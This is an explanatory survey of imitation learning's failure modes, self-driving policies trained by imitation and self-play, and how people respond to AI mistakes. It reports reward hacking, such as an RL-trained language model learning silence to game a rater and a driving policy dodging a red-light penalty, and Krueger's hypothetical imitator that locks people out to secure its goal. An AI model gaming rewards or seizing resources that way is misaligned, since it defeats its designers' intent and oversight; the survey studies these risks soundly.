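A policy trained by imitation is especially likely to rely on its own past actions. Suppose a log records a driver's action ten times a second and the driver changes action every five seconds. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the log 98% of the time but never starts to brake. Researchers call this the *copycat problem*. In the related *inertia problem*, a policy that receives the car's speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped, so it may never pull away from a junction, even an empty one.

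Wang and colleagues compared two policies that learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received the car's recent path. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the experiment.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
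| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy with more information predicted human driving better but drove worse. The collision figures varied a lot between runs, so the ratio of about two to one is uncertain. Still, de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Pong when they added a symbol to the screen showing the player's previous action. In both cases, a designer who chose the policy that best predicted recorded behaviour would have picked the worse one.

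Their remedy trains one network to act on many different subsets of its inputs, then tests which subset contains the real causes. It can do this by asking an expert about situations where the subsets lead to the most disagreement over what to do, or by letting the network act on different subsets and comparing the rewards. DAgger also helps with this problem, because the expert will answer "brake" in situations where the light is off, but their remedy needed far fewer questions. However, the number of subsets doubles with every input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion.

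*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticises the earlier tests as simplified because the researchers had added the misleading clue themselves. Its method targets only the copying of previous actions. Knowing that clue in advance makes the problem easier, and the policy can learn from recordings alone.

These specialised remedies haven't produced a general one. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that nobody has shown a fix for one form of the problem to work on another, and calls all forms of it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. It also describes a form that more data can't fix, in which a small network learns to correct a larger policy. The small network's training target is the operator's action minus the larger policy's action. Since it also receives the larger policy's action as an input, it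 can reproduce that part of the target exactly by copying.

### Averaging two good actions

Some imitators fail because their demonstrators acted correctly but in different ways. Suppose a robot is approaching a pillar, and half the demonstrators steer 30 degrees left while the rest steer 30 degrees right. Ablett and colleagues note that behaviour cloning typically trains a policy to output the single action with the smallest squared error. Steering 30 degrees either way has a squared error of 0 for half the demonstrations and 60² = 3,600 for the other half, an average of 1,800. Steering straight ahead has a squared error of 30² = 900 for all of them. Training therefore favours driving into the pillar, which no demonstrator did.

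The remedy is to let the policy represent several options, for instance by predicting a probability for each direction or by using a diffusion policy, so that it can choose left or right. Committing to a short chunk of actions also keeps it from choosing left at one step and right at the next.

### What an optimiser finds in an imperfect imitator

The problems so far arise in systems trained only to imitate people. Reinforcement learning can make an imitator's flaws worse by searching for those that increase reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues explain why the KL penalty gives only limited protection when the base policy is an imperfect imitator.

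KL divergence depends on the order in which it compares two policies. Consider again a car dazzled by low sun.

| | Human drivers | Learned imitator | Policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or hold speed | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Accelerate hard | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Training an imitator makes KL(human‖imitator) small. This divergence weights each action by how often people take it, so it is large mainly when the imitator misses things that people do. Giving 1% probability to something people never do adds only 0.01. The penalty in reinforcement learning then limits KL(policy‖imitator), which is only 0.14 here even though the new policy accelerates ten times as often as the imitator. For safety, the designer needs KL(policy‖human) to be small, but it is infinite because the policy sometimes does something people never do. Limiting the first two divergences therefore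 doesn't limit the third.

A good imitator can't easily avoid giving some probability to strange actions. In a new situation it has no evidence about what the demonstrator would do, so ruling any action out would be overconfident. An optimiser can then seek out the most rewarding action the imitator hasn't ruled out.

Cohen and colleagues state this precisely in Theorem 1 for an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. After something happens for the first time, some policy can earn almost the highest achievable reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays small. The limit on that divergence depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the new event and the target score, not on how safely the demonstrator behaves.

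The proof pairs each model of the demonstrator with a second model that behaves identically until the new event and then maximises reward. Because the event has never happened, both models fit all past data equally well, and the second has less weight only because its program is slightly longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, it has about a millionth of the original's weight. A policy can then follow these second models with a total divergence of about 14 nats, however long it runs.

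More demonstrations barely help. Each one can make it harder to find a simple event that hasn't happened yet, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

The theorem is worrying if earning almost the highest reward is itself dangerous, for instance because tampering with the reward is the surest way to do it. No real network is the idealised imitator, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art.

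One copy of the model played a student, and another played a teacher that earned more reward when an automatic rater scored the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rater gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5 out of 1. Starting the silence used much of the teacher's budget, but continuing it used little. With a budget of 10, the teacher learned to say nothing only some of the time.

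A budget of 10 allows behaviour that the base model would show in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 human conversations. The trained teacher's behaviour therefore probably differed more from that of people than from the base model's imitation of them. GPT-3.5, another language model, chose the original teacher over the trained ones in 85 to 89% of comparisons.

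The experiment confirms only part of the argument. It shows an optimiser amplifying a simple behaviour that the imitator had failed to rule out, but the models were too weak to test what happens when a capable system finds a dangerous way to earn reward. The result is also based on only six training runs, after the team discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

Since the paper appeared in 2024, some developers have started training reasoning models without the penalty, as ByteDance did with its DAPO method in 2025. It is unclear how many of the strongest closed models of late 2026 were still trained with it. Dropping the penalty doesn't answer the criticism, because it removes even the limited protection the penalty gave.

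Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this by using the conservative imitator as the base policy, which changes the principle to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator's models may disagree so much that no action fits the budget, so the system must be allowed to do nothing and ask a person. They accept that this would limit a system that could do much better work than people.

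In robot tests, Ahmed and Begum found a weakness in the suggested substitute, a comparison of several separately trained networks. They trained five versions of a policy and checked whether disagreement between them predicted failure. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.525, barely better than chance (0.5), because the versions tended to choose the same wrong action. An imitator that asks for help only when its models disagree would not have asked in those cases.

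### Imitating a planner

An imitator might also copy the process behind people's decisions and get it slightly wrong. In the online post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that because people plan, a flexible network biased toward simple explanations may learn to predict their decisions by planning too. Its planning probably won't match human planning exactly, and a planner with slightly wrong goals could be dangerous, because gaining resources or avoiding interference helps with almost any goal.

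In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, or wants only a limited amount of something, and an imitator learns the planning without the limit. The administrator who frees disk space on a company's servers, for instance, wants enough space for the next month and stops once there is enough. An imitator with the goal of keeping space free forever might choose the same actions on every recorded day. With wider access, it might lock everyone else out so that nobody could fill the disks again.

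Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is and offers three replies. People often base decisions on information that the imitator doesn't have, so the network may learn something quite unlike human planning. Its mistakes may be small enough to do little harm. Designers could also choose types of network that can't easily plan.

The last reply has a drawback, since a network that can't plan will imitate people poorly at work that needs planning. Cohen and Hutter argue that a learner has to fit all its data, which offers more protection because it rules out any planner whose choices differ from people's in the recordings. But it can't rule out a planner that would differ only in unrecorded situations, just as past data can't separate the twins in Theorem 1 from the original models. Krueger's post presents no experiment, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how likely it is.

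Jain and colleagues' robot is a planner by design. Its program searches eight actions ahead and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. Engineers can read this eight-action horizon in the code and change it. If a planner had formed inside a network, they would have to infer its horizon from its behavior.

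## How closely should a self-driving policy follow human driving?

Driving is a good test of how much imitation a system needs, because researchers have recordings of human drivers, fast simulators and several ways to measure crashes. Many use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains about 500,000 nine-second traffic scenes. Each scene includes the road layout and everyone's movements, so researchers can replace one recorded driver with a policy and compare the two drives. Policies range from those that learn only from such recordings to those that learn without any human driving data, by trial and error among copies of themselves, a method called *self-play*.

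### Imitation alone and practice alone

Imitation works worst in the most dangerous situations. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained policies on over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. They ranked ten-second test clips by how likely an earlier Waymo planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. A policy trained only to imitate the human drivers, using all the data, collided or left the road in 4.4% of clips overall, but in 9.7% of the hardest 1%.

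Self-play exposes cars to many dangerous situations, since they drive almost at random early in training. However, the cars need to coordinate only with each other. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that such cars have no built-in reason to prefer one side of the road. The cars may also drive closer together than human reaction times allow.

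In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for the equivalent of 57 years. In 63 tests, two copies of the policy approached a junction or roundabout where the car on the side road should have given way. They never collided, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the line that marks who has priority changed the outcome of only one test. A human on the main road would expect to go first and might not slow down for a car that pulled out.

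The policy also exploited a gap in its penalty for running red lights. The simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car sometimes went around it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of 110 red-light violations the researchers watched.

Designers can close such gaps by adding rewards and penalties. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system with nine tuned reward terms, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. It rarely ran red lights in the same benchmark, although Sisask and colleagues believe its red-light penalty was very similar to theirs.

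A policy's performance among copies of itself is weak evidence of how it will drive in other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) scored policies from 0 to 100 on 1,000 highly interactive scenes. A self-play policy scored 59 among cars trained in the same way and 37 among recorded human drivers. The researchers conclude that it had overfitted to its training partners. But a simple rule-based driver also fell, from 21 to 12, so part of the drop probably comes from the recordings, in which other cars can't react. An imitation policy did slightly better among recorded drivers, scoring 38 compared with 34 among the self-play cars.

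### Early combinations

Lu and colleagues combined the two methods by adding a reward to imitation. The reward depended only on the car's distance from other objects and from the edge of the road, and the policy learned everything else from recordings of human driving. Where human data is plentiful, both imitation and the reward influence the policy, but in unfamiliar situations the reward dominates.

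The next table compares policies trained on the hardest 10% of clips. Closed-loop imitation trains a policy in a simulator to produce whole drives that resemble human ones.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of clips | Failures, all clips | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
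| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination helped most in dangerous scenes. On all clips, it did no better than closed-loop imitation, and it covered less ground.

The combined policy also failed in different ways. The researchers sorted 40 failures of each policy by type. The combined policy scraped past objects 8 times, compared with 16 for closed-loop imitation, and left the road twice instead of 8 times. But it had 7 collisions after entering the wrong lane or merging badly, while closed-loop imitation had none. Other cars hit it 15 times, compared with 6, because it was no longer where the recorded human driver had been.

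Cornelisse and Vinitsky started from self-play instead and added a KL penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. On 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, cars trained by pure self-play collided in 8.9% of cases when driving among copies of themselves and 27.3% when driving among recorded human drivers. With the penalty, these rates fell to 6.4% and 14.7%. The cloned policy alone collided about as often among recorded drivers, at 14.4%, but reached its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for self-play with the penalty.

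### Thirty minutes of human driving

The same approach worked much better with a faster simulator. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, compared with 140 million steps in the 2024 study. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

They first cloned a policy, the *anchor*, from a small set of recordings and then froze it. A new policy learned by self-play, earning 1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Training minimised

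*L*(self-play) + 0.075 × KL(anchor‖policy)

The first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss. The second averages the divergence over the situations that the new policy's own driving leads to, so the anchor also guides the policy where there are no recordings.

The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes. They counted a collision as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving toward it. SMART is a leading imitation model.

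| Method | Human driving used | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | At-fault collisions among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
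| SMART | 30 minutes | 9.5% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Cornelisse and colleagues found that thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and that more data barely helped. When the other drivers were recorded humans instead of copies of the policy, the at-fault rate rose by 1.5 percentage points for pure self-play and by close to 0.2 points for the best anchored policies.

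The 30-minute anchor doesn't narrow the gap if every collision counts, because collisions that were not the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. The gap is 1.7 points for pure self-play and 1.8 with the anchor. The rise in these collisions may be partly chance, but slower driving could also explain it. Anchored cars took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for the self-play cars, which raced to their destinations. A slower car is on the road longer, and a recorded car coming up behind it can't brake to avoid it.

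The anchor also made at-fault crashes less violent. Without it, 23% changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which serious injuries become much more likely. With it, 2% did, or about one crash. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The average fell much less, from 2.1 to 1.8 metres per second, but 2.1 is too low to fit the paper's breakdown of crashes by severity.

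The method takes more from human driving than the "pinch" of data suggests, because its simulator also used up to 50,000 recorded scenes for roads, starting positions and destinations. When the simulator had only ten of these scenes, the at-fault rate was 14% even with the 30-minute anchor.

The result is also not good enough for a real road. The policy had an at-fault collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes, or roughly one every 20 minutes. In the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed, its rate was 2.6%, almost the same as the 2.7% for SMART with 52 days of data. However, SMART finished far fewer of these scenes without an incident.

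The penalty, KL(anchor‖policy), stays small even when the policy adds actions that people almost never take. For the dazzled car that accelerates hard in one case out of ten, it is about 0.11, whereas KL(policy‖anchor) would be about 1.06. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that rare human actions stay rare, and the −1 for a collision has to discourage the dangerous ones.

Practice with copies may not be essential either. Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies trained directly against recorded drivers had even fewer at-fault collisions (0.2 to 0.3%) when driving among them, but did worse among copies. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy that practised with up to ten copies had no consistent advantage over one that controlled a single car.

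### A stronger model of human drivers

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger source of human behaviour. Its reference model learned from the Waymo recordings to predict how every vehicle in a scene will move next. This model takes the whole scene as input, whereas the policy in training receives only what is near its own car.

SPACeR adds a bonus to the policy's task reward, α log π_ref(*a* | *s*), which is higher when this reference model assigns the chosen action *a* a higher probability in situation *s*. Training also subtracts β × KL(policy‖reference) from the objective. With the policy as the first argument, the KL divergence heavily penalises actions that are unlikely under the reference model. The weights α and β set the strength of the bonus and the penalty.

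The team trained for a billion steps on 10,000 scenes. They used Waymo's realism score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic in speed, spacing and position on the road. CAT-K is a version of SMART with further training in simulation.

| Method | Realism score | Distance from the recorded path, best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
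| Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

Chang and colleagues report that SPACeR collided and left the road less often than either imitation model, SMART (17% collision rate) or CAT-K (6%). In this test the policy controls every vehicle, and only pedestrians and cyclists follow recordings. The collision rates therefore measure how well copies of a policy drive among each other. They don't show whether the policy performs differently among recorded drivers, as Cornelisse and colleagues found in their work.

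Most of the improvement came from the KL penalty. With the task reward alone, a policy scored 0.70. Adding only the bonus for likely actions lowered the score to 0.69, because the policy became less varied, while adding only the penalty raised it to 0.73. Even a weak reference model, which scored only 0.64 itself, produced a policy that scored 0.73. With the penalty in place, the team could also remove the reward for reaching the destination, which tends to make cars hurry.

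### Similar driving, different crashes

A high realism score doesn't mean that a policy is safe. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, SMART scored 0.755 and the policy that used 30 minutes of human data scored 0.725, but SMART had more than twice as many at-fault collisions. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which their policy lost points for continuing legally along the road when the recorded driver had turned into a car park. They also show that a policy can gain points by repeating a collision that appears in the recording only because of sensor noise.

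The score also doesn't show that a policy fails as people do, since it mostly reflects ordinary driving and crashes depend on rare extremes. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two statistical models of how driving varies. The one based on the bell curve, in which large deviations are extremely rare, produced far too few crashes, while the one that allowed more large deviations produced a crash rate statistically indistinguishable from the real one. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) warns that a simulator can reproduce realistic driving and still get the frequency of dangerous events wrong. Its method sets the rates of human errors separately so that simulated crashes match real statistics.

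*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the most direct comparison of failures, using a learned model of traffic at one roundabout. Simulated vehicles crashed about once every 8,000 km, while real ones crashed once every 8,300 km. The mix of crash types and severities also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. A learned model can therefore reproduce human failures, but the designers of this one deliberately included crashes so that others could test cars against them. Cornelisse and colleagues compared the severity of crashes with and without the anchor, but did not compare either set with crashes that people cause.

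Crashes of automated vehicles already on the road differ from those of human-driven ones. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* compares 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,133 of human-driven ones. Pedestrians made up 3% of those involved in the automated-vehicle crashes and 15% in the human-driven ones. Automated vehicles crashed more often in work zones and while slowing down. But nearly half of the automated vehicles had only driver assistance, and the two groups may have driven on different roads, so the differences can't be attributed to how closely the software imitates people.

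### Copying people's faults

One reason not to follow human driving too closely is that people sometimes speed, drive tired or get distracted. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* reports that speeding accounted for 13.1% of human factors in crashes of other motor vehicles, fatigue for 12.1% and distraction for 9.8%. Distraction reached 28.7% for cars with low-level automation, which still require the driver's attention. News reports are not a representative sample, but a company that collects demonstrations from customers with driver assistance should expect some to come from inattentive drivers.

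A policy can learn the effects of distraction from human drivers even if it is never distracted itself. If a driver looks down and brakes two seconds late, the recording shows the car continuing toward a clearly visible obstacle. A policy that makes a new random choice ten times a second is unlikely to repeat the whole lapse, because it would have to choose not to brake 20 times in a row. A policy that remembers its recent actions could reproduce the lapse by repeating them, which is known as the copycat problem.

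Close imitation also wastes the machine's advantages. Its sensors can cover all directions at once, and it can start braking sooner than a person. Training may not require recordings of human driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a policy trained without any human trajectories achieved the best results to date on HUGSIM, a driving benchmark in which the policy's actions affect its next observations.

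Designers can choose which drivers a policy learns from. Cornelisse and colleagues trained only on data from the Waymo car in each scene, which an expert drove, and left out the surrounding drivers because their recordings were noisier and the quality of their driving was unknown. Designers can also filter out clips with speeding or crashes. But a filter that discards every clip with hard braking also discards the emergencies a policy most needs to learn from, and a filter can easily miss late braking that doesn't end in a crash.

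A reward can correct some faults that remain. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's data, replaying the recorded drivers' actions took the car off the road more than 12% of the time, largely because the recordings were imperfect. The policies trained with these actions left the road only 2 to 4% of the time, because the simulator ended the drive without a reward when they did. The same reward would not correct speeding, because speeding isn't part of it.

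The evidence therefore favours guiding a policy lightly toward the behaviour of well-chosen drivers over imitating them closely. The 30-minute anchor drove poorly, completing only 37% of scenes without an incident among recorded traffic, but it still made the self-play policy slow down, keep its distance and give way more often, while the reward taught it to avoid collisions. These results come from simulation, and nobody yet knows how well they carry over to real traffic.

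### Do people run into cars that brake unexpectedly?

A car that brakes when no person would may surprise the driver behind. Early crash reports seem to support this. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that 62% of crashes were rear-end collisions, compared with about 30% for conventional cars. That share could also be higher because other crashes became rarer. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them rear-end. If a self-driving system prevented three quarters of the other 70 but none of the 30, rear-end collisions would make up about 63% of its crashes without becoming more frequent.

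Many of the automated cars hit from behind were doing nothing surprising. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* describes 14 crashes over 2.1 million miles in Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In nine, another vehicle hit Google's stationary car from behind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 16 rear-end collisions, two of them simulated, and in all but one the other vehicle struck the Waymo. By the company's account, eight happened while the Waymo was stopped or slowing gradually for traffic or a traffic control such as a red light, so at least half of the collisions from behind involved no sudden braking.

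*Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found that deceleration raised the odds of a rear-end crash by 49%, and suggests that self-driving cars brake faster than the people behind them can react. It also cites earlier research in which test cars were more likely to be in rear-end crashes while driving themselves than after the automation had been switched off. However, human drivers also get hit from behind when they slow down, and test drivers may switch off the automation in particular kinds of traffic, which could skew the comparison. A convincing study would compare automated and human drivers braking in the same place with the same traffic behind them.

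Simulations with recorded traffic can't determine how closely a self-driving policy should follow human driving, because the recorded cars don't react to what the self-driving car does. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a car trained only on rewards slows down in a junction and is hit from behind by a recorded car, but a real driver might have braked.

A self-driving car that reacts faster than a person can brake more gently and still stop in the same distance. Suppose a person driving at 50 km/h takes 1.5 seconds to react to an obstacle, then brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops after about 33 metres. A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds can stop in the same distance by braking at 3.2 metres per second squared. If the driver behind is one second back, also takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 8, that driver will hit the car that brakes hard but stop in time behind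 the one that brakes gently. Here the designer should make the car brake as gently as careful people do, but start sooner.

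## Do people cope better with failures that look human?

Institutions have had a long time to learn how people fail. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that casinos rotate dealers because people slip when they repeat a task for too long, and that hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none is left inside a patient. These routines work because human mistakes follow a pattern. People err at the edge of what they know, and their mistakes cluster and become more common with fatigue. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus.

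Schneier and Sanders argued in early 2025 that language models don't follow this pattern. They wrote that a model makes mistakes at seemingly random points and with full confidence, so it might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They suggested two lines of research. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising mistakes more heavily when people find them hard to understand. Or institutions could build new checks, such as repeatedly asking a model the same question in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a human employee wouldn't tolerate.

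Making mistakes more human-like is worthwhile only if people cope better with such mistakes. The experiments support this only in part.

### How far the description still fits

Schneier and Sanders noted that some AI oddities resemble human ones. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, just as they alter people's answers in opinion polls. Some tricks that make models break their rules resemble those that fraudsters use on people, such as pretending to be someone else. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard characters, would never fool a person.

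By late 2026, the strongest models' mistakes were no longer spread evenly. In Kelly and colleagues' test of simple questions, the models tended to make more mistakes on the kinds of question that people answered best, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds. Agreement among people didn't help predict whether the models would get a particular question right either. The models were right 89% of the time on questions that all four human testers had solved, and 93% of the time on those that only three had solved.

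Many of the mistakes look ordinary one at a time. An AI model that sorted the failures classified about 40% as near misses, where the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A second AI model put the share at 32%. In 8% of wrong answers, the tested model had solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. People also accept false premises. Asked about an event that never happened, three of four human testers named a real treaty. Other mistakes are still strange, as when smaller models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

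The claim that AI mistakes are confident has held up best, since the models still gave a definite answer in nearly all their wrong replies. The proposed check is now less effective because the best model tends to repeat its mistakes when asked again, though changing the details of the question may still reveal them.

### What easy mistakes do to trust

People seem to judge machines partly as they judge each other. Madhavan and colleagues found in 2006 that users lose trust in an automated aid when it fails at tasks they find easy. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux explain this as "human projection", in which people assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for a machine, and so take a mistake on an easy task as a sign of general incompetence.

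They tested this with school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and the average person solved 67%, but the problems ChatGPT failed were no harder for people than the ones it solved. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though only about half as strongly as they expected this of another person. They lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

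In a second experiment, 117 participants each made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI. People succeeded 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. The best plan was therefore to give the easy set to people and the hard set to the AI, for an average of 72%. Giving every problem to the AI would average 66%, and giving every problem to people would average about 50%.

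A human-like appearance made participants worse at learning what an AI could do. Of those whose AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% ended up choosing it for both sets, compared with 15% of those who worked with the same AI presented as a neutral "black box". The share that found the best plan was 55% with the human-like version and 73% with the black box.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a parenting chatbot and 905 current or expecting parents. Each parent saw real wrong answers, either more or less reasonable, that other parents had rated as equally useless. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75% more after the less reasonable answers. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the less reasonable answers chose a link to the chatbot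 over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable ones.

The chatbot was accurate most of the time, so the strange mistakes put parents off a useful tool. More parents kept using it when its mistakes looked human, but the advice they got was no better. With a less accurate chatbot, the same effect would lead people to keep trusting it when they should stop.

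### Familiar or merely learnable?

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks also change how much people will pay to use an AI tool. They showed 577 US adults a tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

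More failures lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made no significant difference. Participants bid $0.23 on average after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones.

This doesn't prove that easy mistakes are harmless, because the margin of error is wide enough for an easy mistake to matter about as much as two extra mistakes. Bids were also not a very sensitive measure. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, the chance to use it would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25, depending on the group. That value fell by 20 cents between the first group and the last, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may have given them another reason to bid low.

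Failures on easy tasks lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them slightly more than failures on hard tasks did. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five failures on easy tasks than after five on hard ones. This subgroup result is exploratory, but it suggests that people who follow AI have learned to expect it to fail at simple things.

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing *alignment* from *clarity*. Alignment here means how well a tool's mistakes match what users already expect, and clarity means how certain users are about what the tool can and can't do. Alignment helps users reach clarity after fewer examples, but experience or an obvious pattern can also produce clarity. In the experiment, both groups saw mistakes that depended on the complexity of the diagram, so both patterns were about equally easy to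 learn.

A calculator has both properties without being human-like. It is far better than any person at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it can and can't do. The researchers propose a follow-up in which mistakes depend on something obscure, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or occur at random. They expect such mistakes to reduce reliance more than mistakes on easy tasks do.

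### Guessing the next mistake from the last answer

Users of a general-purpose AI system can try only a few of the tasks it might do, so they have to guess how well it will do the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. They were more likely to revise it after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

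The paper shows why a more capable model can serve people worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. It gets everything right. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user sees it solve an advanced problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal amounts of arithmetic and both kinds of calculus. It gets a third of the work wrong.

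Vafa and colleagues then used the survey to predict what people would expect of eight models, and compared those predictions with how the models performed. For users who would rely on a model if it was more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best. For users who require 99%, GPT-4 matched them worst, with a score of 0.379, and a much smaller model, Alpaca, matched them best, with 0.392. The low scores are a bigger problem than the ranking. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so scores this low imply that people would have given every model roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong.

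These models are now old, but people probably still have the habit. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't. A late-2026 model that solves three versions of a puzzle and fails the fourth is just as likely to mislead them.

### Taking over from a failing car

In a car that needs a human backup, trust matters less than whether the driver is ready when the automation fails. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, studied this in a driving simulator with 36 people aged 25 to 30. The car controlled its own speed and stayed in its lane while the driver could do a task on a tablet. Some failures came without any cue. Others came with visible cues, as when the car reached certain junctions and followed the painted edge line into a right-turn lane instead of going straight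 on behind the car in front. Drivers had learned about this weakness beforehand and could see the junction coming.

A person following another car would be unlikely to make the junction mistake, so it was predictable without being human-like. It still helped drivers prepare. On average, they put their hands on the wheel 1.85 seconds sooner than for failures without cues, and they used the tablet 36% less in the last 30 seconds. But most took over only after the car veered off, and their steering afterwards was less steady, perhaps because the two kinds of failure needed different corrections.

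Hopkins also tested two warnings. One was a takeover request, a beep and a symbol that appeared six seconds before the failure. The other was a reliability display that showed throughout the drive how well the automation was performing, on a seven-level scale, and also beeped six seconds before a failure. Each driver tried only one warning, and drove both with and without it.

| Failure and warning | Hands on the wheel before the failure: without warning, then with | Took over before the failure: without warning, then with |
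|---|---|---|
| Visible cues, takeover request | 21%, then 95% | 5%, then 37% |
| Visible cues, reliability display | 47%, then 100% | 18%, then 94% |
| No cues, takeover request | 6%, then 100% | 0%, then 41% |
| No cues, reliability display | 0%, then 94% | 0%, then 82% |

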